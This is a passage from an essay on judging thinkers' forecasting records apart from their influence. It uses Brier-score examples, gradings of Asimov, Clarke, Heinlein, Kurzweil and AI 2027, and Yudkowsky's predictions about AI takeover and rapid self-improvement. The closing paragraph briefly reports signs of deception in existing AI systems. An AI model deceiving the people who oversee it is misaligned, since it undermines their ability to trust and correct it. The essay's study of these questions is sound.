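Simonton's work also doesn't excuse overconfidence. A thinker who publishes a hundred ideas, gives each a 10% chance of being right and is right about ten is well calibrated despite ninety failures. If the thinker had given each idea a 90% chance, the same record would make them badly overconfident. Garfinkel mostly criticized Yudkowsky for this kind of overconfidence. It may be hard to spend ten years on an idea you think will probably fail, so perhaps originators need some overconfidence to do their work. If so, everyone else has another reason to discount their probabilities.

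### Experts outside their own field

People who admire a thinker for one thing often ask for their opinion on another. In a 2019 paper in *Mind*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne used the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement on questions in fields where they lack expertise. They may not know the other field's evidence or may lack the skills to assess it, and they often don't notice, because being competent in their own field feels much the same as being competent in general. Ballantyne thought recognising the problem should usually make experts less confident about questions outside their field.

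His opening example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and the Peace Prize in 1962. In 1970 Pauling published a bestselling book claiming that large doses of vitamin C could prevent colds, and he later argued that they could prolong the lives of cancer patients. He and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported in 1976 that 100 terminally ill patients who took the vitamin had lived about four times as long as similar patients in hospital records. The comparison was weak because patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, and doctors may have chosen to treat those who were likely to live longer.

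Doctors at the Mayo Clinic then ran randomised trials of vitamin C for cancer. The first, published in 1979, found no benefit. Pauling objected that most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, which might have damaged their immune systems. The second, in 1985, enrolled patients who hadn't had chemotherapy, and again found no benefit. Pauling rejected that result too. He was less wrong about colds. A 2013 Cochrane review found that taking vitamin C regularly did not make colds rarer in the general population, but shortened adults' colds by about 8%. In a few trials of marathon runners, skiers and soldiers under severe physical stress, regular vitamin C roughly halved the risk of a cold.

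Experts can do important work outside their own fields, as Pauling did. In 1949 he and his colleagues traced sickle cell anaemia to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, though he was a chemist with no medical training. The main difficulty was chemical, so his skills applied. Finding out whether vitamin C helps cancer patients requires comparing groups of people fairly, and knowledge of chemical bonds is little help with that. He also made serious mistakes much closer to his own expertise, such as proposing a three-stranded structure for DNA. An onlooker should therefore ask which skills a question needs and whether the expert has shown them, whatever their field.

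Tetlock's results suggest that knowing a subject and forecasting it are surprisingly separate skills. He had people predict events inside and outside their specialties. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, experts forecasting in their own field did about as well on average as educated professionals forecasting outside theirs. Experts were more inclined to overpredict rare events. But people who did well in their own field also tended to do well outside it. Their way of handling evidence apparently carried over, and a reader can look for it in anyone's forecasts.

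The risk from AI doesn't clearly belong to any one field. An estimate depends on machine learning, economics, computer security and guesses about how institutions will behave, so almost everyone who gives one, including Hinton and Yudkowsky, is judging some questions outside their expertise.

### Questions that take decades to settle

The economists' forecasts could be checked within months, and DellaVigna and Pope had run their experiment before asking anyone to predict it. It is hard to say how much this evidence applies to questions about the end of the century. The closest test so far is a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global risks gave probabilities for near and distant events. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI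 expert.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored forecasts on the questions that had already resolved. Overall, neither the superforecasters nor the experts were clearly more accurate. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, an AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%.

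The institute had recruited people for their expertise or forecasting record, and did not compare famous experts with obscure ones. The tournament therefore can't show whether a pioneer would have done better than either group. People's accuracy on the early questions also had no clear relationship to their estimates of extinction risk. Someone who deferred to the most accurate forecasters could still find them divided on that risk.

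## How to score a record apart from its influence

Studies of fame and citations compare groups of people, so they can't show how reliable any one thinker is. To find that out, somebody has to go through what the thinker wrote and check it. Influence can distort the work at every stage, because people remember a famous author's successes and read the vague predictions generously. A critic can make the opposite mistake by collecting only failures. The following procedure guards against both:

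1. Collect dated statements, however few people read them. An unread blog post is as good evidence of what its author believed as a bestseller. If the list comes mostly from articles about the thinker, it probably contains whatever seemed memorable afterwards. Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded the records of many futurists, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise.

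2. Fix the sampling rule before looking at outcomes. The rule might be every forecast in the thinker's first three books. Someone who already knows the outcomes will tend to pick the examples that suit them, and a list that keeps changing after the first results is a bad sign. The choice of thinker needs a rule too. A commenter on *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see?* could have named Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, but only because they disagreed with him and expected him to look bad.

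3. Separate direction, timing, mechanism and confidence. Suppose a geologist is certain that magma under a volcano's north side will make it erupt by 2015, and it erupts from the south side in 2017. She was right that it would erupt, two years out on the date, wrong about the cause and too confident. A scorer who gives full credit for whichever part came true has skipped this step.

4. Compare the thinker with informed contemporaries. Predicting what everyone expects takes no special insight, so a high success rate means little if nobody has checked what others thought. Luu reports that Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his resolved bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with unrealistic opinions.

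5. Set aside outcomes the thinker helped to cause. Otherwise the score will partly measure influence. A scorer who removes the successes of this kind but keeps the failures has made the record look worse than it is.

6. Count linked predictions once. If someone predicts cheaper chips, and therefore cheaper phones and cameras, one good guess can produce three successes. The scorer can average the three results and treat the average as one. If leaving out a single topic changes the total a great deal, there are probably more links to find.

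7. Weigh age, relevance and visible learning. A recent forecast about the same subject deserves more weight than an old one about something else, and people who study their mistakes may improve. Steve Yegge, a programmer whose predictions Luu had graded, thought that readers were scoring him too generously. Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine in the 1970s in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", and eventually denied having made predictions. Anyone who forgives a thinker's early failures must also discount the early successes.

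8. Have someone judge the statements without knowing who wrote them or how people received them. Old predictions can sound sillier than they were. Gavin Leech, who worked on a study of mid-century writers described below, often smirked at a claim and then realised that it had come true under a different name. If judges change their marks when they learn the author's name, reputation is affecting the score.

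### A worked example

Once the claims are chosen, a Brier score can grade the probabilities. For n claims, where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't), the formula is:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Some accounts, including AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, use a version that runs from 0 to 2, so their figures are twice as large.

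Suppose a pioneer assigns a probability of 90% to each of five claims, and three come true. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81)/5, or 0.33. Informed contemporaries gave each claim 20%. They get 0.64 for each claim that came true and 0.04 for each that didn't, which averages 0.40. Lower scores are better, so the pioneer did better than the contemporaries despite being overconfident.

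Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have beaten them both with a score of 0.25. The pioneer would have scored 0.24 by saying 60% each time, but nobody knew in advance that three of the five claims would come true. Five claims are also too few to prove overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 90% to five independent claims will get three or fewer right about 8% of the time.

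Now suppose that one of the three successes was "researchers will take this seriously", and that the pioneer brought this about by campaigning for it. Removing the claim reverses the ranking:

| Probability given to each claim | Score on all five | Score without the claim about researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer, 90% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Contemporaries, 20% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Know-nothing, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
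| Hindsight correction, 60% | 0.24 | 0.26 |

These figures depend on the pioneer having stated probabilities, which most thinkers don't do. If the pioneer had only written that five things "will" happen, one scorer might read this as 90% and another as 70%. The score on all five claims would be 0.33 at 90% and 0.25 at 70%, a gap as large as many real differences between forecasters.

### When dropping a claim is fair

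Dropping the claim about researchers seems fair because it tested the pioneer's persuasiveness more than any belief about the subject. A politician who predicts she will win an election, then campaigns hard and wins, hasn't shown that she understands the economy.

But the same rule must apply to failures. Suppose one of the pioneer's two failures was a prediction that governments would fund the research, and the pioneer had campaigned for that too. If the scorer removes both claims, two successes and one failure remain. The pioneer scores 0.28 and the contemporaries 0.44, so the pioneer is ahead again. A scorer who sees the results before deciding which kinds of claim to exclude can therefore choose who comes out ahead.

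Influence can also make a sound prediction fail. If an engineer warns that a dam will burst within a year and its owners repair it, the dam may stand only because of her warning. A scorer can reasonably leave the prediction out of her record if the engineer meant that the dam would burst unless somebody acted. Ehrlich's famine prediction doesn't qualify for this exception, because he wrote that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

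An outcome can be a good test of a thinker's belief even if the thinker helped cause it. Luu recalls that the semiconductor industry published a roadmap predicting how fast transistors would shrink, and companies then raced to beat it. The roadmap may have sped up the work, but it couldn't have made smaller transistors function if they were physically impossible. Ray Kurzweil founded a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated typewriter, which he expected by 1985. Luu marks that prediction wrong, so Kurzweil's incentive and company weren't enough to make it come true. Persuasion alone can more easily fulfill predictions about what people will believe or fund.

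In most cases the thinker is one cause among several, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. An honest scorer gives the score with and without the disputed claim. If the ranking changes, readers can see that it depends on a guess about causes.

A claim that doesn't belong in the score may still be useful evidence. If other researchers checked a pioneer's idea independently before accepting it, their acceptance should count once, as their own opinion, and not again as a successful forecast by the pioneer.

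### Three science-fiction writers

Few people have scored long-range thinkers carefully. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy searched for systematic evaluations of long-range forecasts and found only a few, all with serious limitations. A basic problem was vague wording, which can make a forecast impossible to judge.

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a new attempt, which scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen had responded to such ideas by asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, without selecting those famous for being right. Karnofsky therefore asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the three writers. Arb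 used only their essays, nonfiction books and interviews, so it scored them on something they weren't famous for. The choice isn't perfectly neutral, because writers who imagined the future badly may have been less likely to stay famous.

Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and extracted hundreds of predictions. Scorers marked each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something with no trend behind it. The difficulty rating partly substitutes for a comparison with contemporaries, although scorers had to guess what people expected decades earlier. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. It offered readers $5 for each entry it changed because of their criticism.

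Karnofsky excluded the ambiguous cases from his success rates. The last column below counts them as failures. All the predictions had time horizons of at least 30 years.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate counting them as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
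| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

How a scorer treats ambiguous predictions matters more when there are few predictions to score. Among Asimov's difficult, dated predictions about technology, five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous. His success rate is 83% if the scorer drops the ambiguous ones and 50% if the scorer counts them as failures.

The difficulty of the predictions also matters. On difficult predictions, Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong, while Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong. Some of Heinlein's successes were easy, such as predicting no time travel. Asimov's were more impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but that people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

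Karnofsky concluded that Asimov looked quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious, and that their combined record was "fine". He admitted this was a judgement call, because there was no clear benchmark for a good record. He chose not to have Arb assess how confident the writers were. He wanted to know whether people could make non-obvious predictions that sometimes came true. That is closer to Ngo's question about whose ideas deserve attention than to Garfinkel's about whose probabilities to trust.

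Karnofsky's essay gives an example of the difference. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* to be accurate. Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had been 90 to 95% confident and so were grossly overconfident. If they gave every forecast 90%, their Brier score would be about 0.45. At 45% each, it would improve to about 0.25. Karnofsky was more impressed that they got nearly half of their interesting predictions right, and both reactions are reasonable.

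In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tested whether an AI model could make such studies cheaper. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had identified in a newspaper article by Asimov, and gave seven of those 10 the same mark as Arb. The model's marks were generally harsher, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring them closer to Arb's, so the agreement isn't an independent check. He thought Brier scores were inappropriate for predictions like these, but that openly subjective marks could still be informative.

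### A stricter grader

Luu took his main sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. He counted near misses as failures and did not grade statements that something "may" happen. Under these rules, Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Peter Diamandis, who had co-founded an organisation with Kurzweil, had claimed that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were correct, citing the same list that Luu graded.

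Even Luu's figures were generous in one respect, because he gave credit for predictions that came true for the wrong reason. Dixon correctly predicted that software would stay full of bugs, but he thought this would happen because programmers would always be busy rewriting it for new chips. According to Luu, that rewriting causes almost none of the bugs. A reader who relied on Dixon's explanation would learn little about when software might improve.

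Luu thought Karnofsky had overstated the science-fiction writers' results. He argued that near misses should count as failures, and that Arb had marked as right some passages that weren't predictions, including a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. But he accepted that all three writers would score much better than his futurists even if near misses counted as failures.

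Strict grading can also mislead, by giving too little credit to predictions that were nearly right. Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of nine for the predictions as written, but said he would deserve seven or eight for getting the direction right. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, gives the example of someone in 1960 who predicts an unlikely event for 2010. If the event happens in 2011, the prediction is technically wrong, but it is much better than predicting an event for 1965 that still hasn't happened. By scoring timing separately, a scorer can record both that the event happened and that the date was wrong.

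The reply also re-examined Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. Volunteers had marked 105 of them on a scale from 1, for true, to 5, for false. Luu found that only three had an average mark that rounded to "true". But the number of true predictions depends on how the scorer combines the marks:

| Rule for counting a prediction as true | Number out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average mark below 1.5 | 3 |
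| Middle mark is 1 | 6 |
| Average mark below 2 | 8 |
| Most common mark is 1 | 14 |

If five people give marks of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5, the middle and most common marks are both 1, but the average is 2.4. Similarly, the most common mark for Kurzweil's prediction about cochlear implants was 1 and the average was about 2.5, probably because the volunteers disagreed about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant. His success rate can therefore range from 3 to 13% on the same facts about 2019, depending on how the marks are combined.

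Apart from Kurzweil, Karnofsky and Luu judged different people, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement comes from Luu's strictness. Luu added several people he remembered as good predictors, including Yegge and Caplan, and warned that choosing them this way could introduce bias. His main finding was that accurate predictors knew their subjects in detail and examined their past mistakes, while the futurists applied a few big ideas to everything. The finding fits Tetlock's work on foxes and hedgehogs, but a comparison with people chosen from memory supports it only weakly.

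### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

Numerical predictions with dates make a record easier to score, but the scorer still has to make choices. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. They graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 and updated that July.

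The original grading focused on timing. It estimated how fast each quantity was changing in the real world compared with the scenario, so 100% would mean progress was exactly on schedule. The overall estimate was roughly 65%. The grading rated most of the scenario's qualitative predictions as on pace, but acknowledged that some had been easy because they were already true when the scenario came out.

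The 65% depends on how they handled linked predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was growing mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 would have been 75%, and the median 84%. They instead grouped related predictions and averaged the groups, which gave the lower figure.

Other results depended on the starting point. The scenario had a leading AI system rising from 72% to 85% on a test of programming ability by mid-2025, but the best real system reached 74.5%. That is 88% of the predicted score but only about a fifth of the predicted improvement. AI Futures Project had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. It told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. The low mark for the speedup prediction therefore partly reflects a mistake about conditions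 when the forecast was made.

A drawing error made another prediction hard to score. The authors had forecast the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, but the graph they published didn't match their model. Real progress was 104% of the pace in a central version of the model and 66% of the pace in the published graph. The model is probably better evidence of what the authors believed, but readers in 2025 saw the graph. An author who can choose between the two scores after seeing the outcome will be tempted to pick the more flattering one, so it was right to report both.

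Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes as *AI 2027*. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 were also too optimistic about the programming test, predicting a score of 88% by the end of the year when the real figure was 81%. *AI 2027* did better on revenue. It predicted $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion, while the survey's respondents predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue.

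It's also unclear how much confidence to attach to each detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said they had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a specific story can be useful even if it is unlikely. If a story has 15 independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 3.5%. Almost any detailed forecast would therefore fail if one wrong detail counted as a refutation.

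Kokotajlo had earned some of his reputation with an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021. "He got it all right," wrote one of his co-authors in *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, so he was wrong only about the timing. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come. Someone with no connection to Kokotajlo should grade the full list of predictions before anyone else relies on it.

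### From a score to a weight

After scoring a thinker, a reader can decide how much to trust their next claim by comparing the probabilities that each forecaster gave the actual outcomes. In the invented example, if the five claims are independent, the pioneer gave the results a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.0073, and the contemporaries gave them 0.2³ × 0.8², or about 0.0051. The ratio is 1.4, so a reader who began by trusting both equally should now give the pioneer 59% of the weight. Without the claim about researchers, the ratio is 0.32 and the pioneer gets 24%.

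Suppose the pioneer gives the next claim of the same kind a 90% probability and the contemporaries again give 20%. The weighted average is 61% if the reader counted the claim about researchers and 37% if not. Five claims settle little when one of them can move the average by 24 points. The weights also rest on the assumption that either the pioneer or the contemporaries had the right probabilities throughout. This is too simple, since both may need correcting.

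*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses the Kelly rule to explain the close connection between this kind of score and betting. The rule gives the share of their money that bettors should stake to make it grow as fast as possible, assuming their probabilities are right. If the pioneer had used it to bet against the contemporaries at odds implying a 20% probability, five bets would have multiplied the pioneer's money by the same 1.4. At even odds, a bettor who is 90% confident stakes 80% each time, so three wins and two losses would have left the pioneer with 23% of the original money. With the same results, someone who was 60% confident would have staked 20% each time and gained about 11%.

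Many bettors stake only a fraction of what the rule recommends, because they can lose so much if they overestimate their advantage. Readers can similarly move only part of the way towards a confident expert's probability until the expert's record is long enough to justify moving further.

A good record also deserves weight only on similar questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on AI tests. But people who agree about future test scores can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests matter. Accurate forecasts of test scores are therefore only modest evidence that someone is right about human-level AI, and even weaker evidence that they are right about whether it would kill everyone.

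Some claims may have no useful record. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong. When few predictions have resolved, the reader's initial trust matters more than the score, and the best way to decide how much trust to start with is to examine the reasoning.

Readers can identify and check the assumptions behind a long-range forecast before its outcome is known. Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy estimated when AI would transform the world. Dan Luu noted that the estimated chance of this happening by 2100 ranged from 34%, if computing got no cheaper after 2025, to 88%, if it became free. He complained that someone without deep expertise in chips had chosen such an important number for future computing prices. A commenter on *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* replied that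 basic physics and past trends limit the plausible values, and that uncertainty about how much computing AI training would need mattered more.

Readers can ask whether any forecast's conclusion holds under reasonable changes to its assumptions, and whether the author has answered the best objections and said what would change their mind. As with scoring the predictions, the person judging these questions should not know the author's name, because a weak step in an argument can seem stronger when it comes from the founder of the field.

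## A disputed record: Eliezer Yudkowsky on technology and AI

Nobody in the 2022 dispute scored Yudkowsky's predictions by a rule chosen in advance. Garfinkel listed examples that counted against Yudkowsky, and commenters answered with points in his favour, many of which concerned his achievements rather than his beliefs. Separating his beliefs from his effects on other people makes the argument easier to follow.

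### How Garfinkel chose his examples

A few years before he wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn how the AI risk community began. He formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had turned out to be wrong. He first planned to present his examples as the main belief of each stage, but he realised he couldn't defend this and called them cherry-picked instead. He thought there was about an even chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

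A critic who answered the list point by point objected that the two clearest mistakes came from the very start of Yudkowsky's career, so they couldn't show a pattern across it. Garfinkel replied that old predictions about transformative technologies are the ones whose outcomes we know. His reply explains why he chose early examples, but it doesn't supply evidence from later in Yudkowsky's career.

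Another commenter found it telling that Garfinkel had gone back 15 years for good examples. Someone replied that its significance depends on how many checkable predictions Yudkowsky had made since. He seems to have made few. He had written that naming particular years was a harmful habit, and that he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. He may be right about that, but avoiding dates and probabilities leaves other people with little they can use to score his accuracy.

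### Nanotechnology by 2010

Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky argued that powerful nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and that someone would almost certainly misuse it. He made this argument in an essay that he wrote mostly at 17 and last revised at about 20. He believed that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, was then suggesting it would arrive in 2013. The commenter from MIRI pointed out that Yudkowsky was about as overconfident as the leading authority, but added that following a mistaken expert isn't a general excuse for being wrong.

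Garfinkel read the essay as predicting human extinction by default. The MIRI commenter thought Yudkowsky might have meant only that some misuse was certain, which would be a more reasonable fear. Garfinkel's reading is natural, because Yudkowsky wrote that civilisation would keep changing until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out. The predicted date was plainly wrong, but the technology never arrived, so nobody found out what people would have done with it.

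The point-by-point critic compared all this to digging up someone's school essays. As a teenager, the critic had believed that each nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in any given year. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology example mattered more than that because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current belief that an emerging technology will very probably kill everyone soon.

Yudkowsky has disowned his early work. One commenter thought it was reasonable to discount his failed predictions because they were 20 years old, but not because he had disowned them, since anybody can disown a mistake. The critic answered that we would trust Yudkowsky less if he had blamed bad luck and said he would make the same predictions again. Both points are fair, and they suggest giving him credit for changing his methods but not for expressing regret. Yudkowsky later wrote about 20,000 words on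 his early errors, including an essay called "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", but Garfinkel found nothing in which he applied the lessons of his nanotechnology mistake to his later forecasts.

The mistake is also weaker evidence of a lasting habit than it first appears. According to the MIRI commenter, Yudkowsky probably expected advanced AI later than most people who worried about it in the early 2010s, and he thought computers would take longer to master the board game Go than Carl Shulman predicted.

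One reader doubted that humanity's survival could count against a prediction of extinction, because nobody would have been alive to see the prediction come true. Another reader replied with a story about two captives, one of whom, Eli, is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. Twelve hours later nothing has happened, and Eli starts to suspect that the light fitting is a bomb. The other captive has good reason not to believe him, because ten minutes without an explosion are enough to lower the odds that the device is a bomb from 99 to 1 in favour to about 10 to 1 against.

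The doubter conceded the point but remained uneasy, because Eli could never have collected on a bet that the bomb would go off. The unease is reasonable, since nobody would be left to credit a correct prediction of extinction, and a forecaster's record on that question can therefore contain only failures. It is fairer to look at the claims that support the prediction, such as when a technology will arrive, because those can come true while everyone is still alive.

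### Superhuman AI from a small team

In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute planned to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It also announced a programming language called Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, remembered finding the idea ludicrous and said that almost no effort went into Flare.

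Yudkowsky also wrote a long paper on how general intelligence might be organised. By 2005 he was describing a successor to this theory that might allow a few brilliant people to build AI. Garfinkel knew of no promising work based on either, though he admitted he hadn't properly read the papers. Yudkowsky later wrote that he no longer considered the original theory useful for building AI.

The critic noted that Yudkowsky had called the 2008 or 2010 date only a guess, and thought that the range up to 2020 wasn't crazy for someone writing in 2000. The MIRI commenter was harsher, and thought it was "very dumb" to expect the institute's first, untested idea to work, and a worse mistake than the dates. That ranking seems right. Many people misjudge when a technology will arrive, but Yudkowsky had also misjudged the quality of his own ideas, which is more relevant to someone who defers to him.

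The commenter who compared Yudkowsky with Szilard praised a forecast from the same period. In 1999 Yudkowsky had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when an AI would improve itself far beyond human ability. The commenter took this as his median, guessed that he would have given about a 15% chance of it happening between 2025 and 2030, and thought that even the smartest of his contemporaries would have said about 1%.

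On those figures, Yudkowsky gave even odds to something that didn't happen by 2020, so a contemporary who gave it 1% came out ahead by about 2 to 1. If it happens by 2030, Yudkowsky will be ahead by 15 to 1. It had not happened by October 2026, although the idea that it might happen soon had become far more respectable than in 1999.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how AI would come to surpass people. Yudkowsky described a small team of programmers who find some deep insights and, working in a basement, write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The AI then improves so fast that it soon overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", meaning data.

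Hanson asked about economic output rising by twenty orders of magnitude, or a factor of a hundred billion billion, in a week. Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that reaching the critical point might take years. Garfinkel thought the prediction would still be extreme at ten orders of magnitude.

Garfinkel found the arguments for it weak. Yudkowsky had pointed out that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte and that human brains seem to differ only modestly in design from those of chimpanzees. Garfinkel replied that a short program might be enough to produce a system as capable as a person, but computing power could still be the main obstacle. An acorn also contains little information, but it needs decades of sunlight to become an oak.

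| Question | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power? | Very little | A great deal | Leading companies use enormous data centres |
| How general is the design? | One simple design for many problems | Many specialised parts | General models handle many kinds of task |
| Who gets there? | One small team | Many organisations | A few large companies, fairly close together |
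| How fast is the step from human level to far beyond it? | Weeks to months | Decades | Unresolved |

The times in the last row are the critic's summary of the two positions, and Christiano cautioned that neither man had been very concrete.

Yudkowsky was wrong about computing power. The MIRI commenter accepted this, and thought Yudkowsky deserved less credit than Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who had foreseen the success of deep learning. But Branwen was amazed that anyone could think the same history vindicated Hanson. A few dozen lines of code can describe the basic design of a modern AI system, and similar designs have taken over one field after another. Hanson had expected separate specialised systems, and had praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer largely by hand. Yudkowsky's point about the genome was therefore a fairly good guide to how short the program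 would be, but not to how much computing power it would need.

The critic cited Christiano as someone who thought Hanson had done badly in the debate. Christiano replied that he had listed many ways in which the world looked more like Hanson's predictions, particularly that progress would be gradual and spread across many developers. He said Hanson's dates for advanced AI were what had looked bad. The critic corrected the comment.

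The sudden jump in AI capabilities that Yudkowsky described could still happen. Companies now use AI to help build its successors, and nobody knows how fast progress will be once AI can do all of that work. But as Garfinkel understood the scenario, AI would have very little effect on the world before the jump, and that part has proved wrong. OpenAI alone was bringing in about $20 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2025.

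### Disputed arguments

The last two examples are harder to judge because people disagree about whether they were mistakes. Yudkowsky recalled that in the early 2010s he put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 50%. Garfinkel thought the arguments of the time couldn't justify such a high estimate.

In a 2016 exchange with Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky summarized those arguments. He said that an intelligent system can have almost any goal, that people and their resources may be useful to it or in its way whatever its goal is, and that AI may become far more capable than people very quickly. He concluded that we should expect a dangerous AI unless somebody works out how to make it safe. A commenter objected that these premises don't make anything highly probable. As stated, they mostly concern what could happen, so putting the chance of doom at 50% also requires an estimate of how often developers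 will give an AI the wrong goals. The critic considered the case tightly argued, put the chance of doom above 50%, and thought it made little difference whether AI took a week or four years to far surpass people.

Readers can't settle this from the record. They would have to decide that Garfinkel is right about the arguments for AI risk before they could count Yudkowsky's 50% as a failure, and if they could judge those arguments themselves, they would have little need to defer to anyone.

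The other disputed example concerns what AI researchers call coherence arguments. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, including avoiding such circles, acts as if maximising the average value of some numerical score. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used such ideas as a foundation for the case that AI is dangerous.

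Rohin Shah has argued that the theorem alone shows very little, since even a robot that twitches pointlessly is maximising a score that rewards those exact twitches. He was more sympathetic to the argument that people build AI to achieve things, so they will probably build systems with goals, and a powerful system with bad goals would be dangerous. Shah thought the talk would lead listeners to the argument he rejected, but that Yudkowsky might have meant the better one and compressed it too much. After reading this, Garfinkel said he would add caveats to the example or drop it.

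Christiano's published list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky is a better guide to this part of the record than a count of Yudkowsky's mistakes. Christiano agreed that AI could well take control from humanity permanently and that the world was not on course to deal with the problem. But he thought researchers could learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, and that Yudkowsky was often much more confident in his conclusions than his arguments justified.

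People can also be too confident about something that is true. The commenters who argued about Yudkowsky's belief in many worlds considered a hypothetical case in which the evidence supports a probability of 99.9% but someone claims 99.99999%. If the belief is true, the extra confidence raises the probability that person gave to the truth by only 0.1%. If it is false, the person gave the truth a probability 10,000 times lower than they should have. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably right about many worlds, but wrong to compare it with the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, which would still be true even if much of modern physics were wrong.

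### The belief that AI would not be safe by default

Garfinkel's list naturally left out the predictions that looked good. The most important is probably that a highly intelligent AI would not automatically share human values. Branwen recalled that even on the fringe mailing lists where people discussed advanced AI in the 1990s and early 2000s, many thought it would be friendly without any special effort. By late 2026, AI companies employed teams to make their systems behave as intended, and Bengio was citing signs of deception in existing systems as a reason for founding LawZero. The early optimists were too relaxed, though none of this shows that the problem is unsolvable or that failure would kill everyone.

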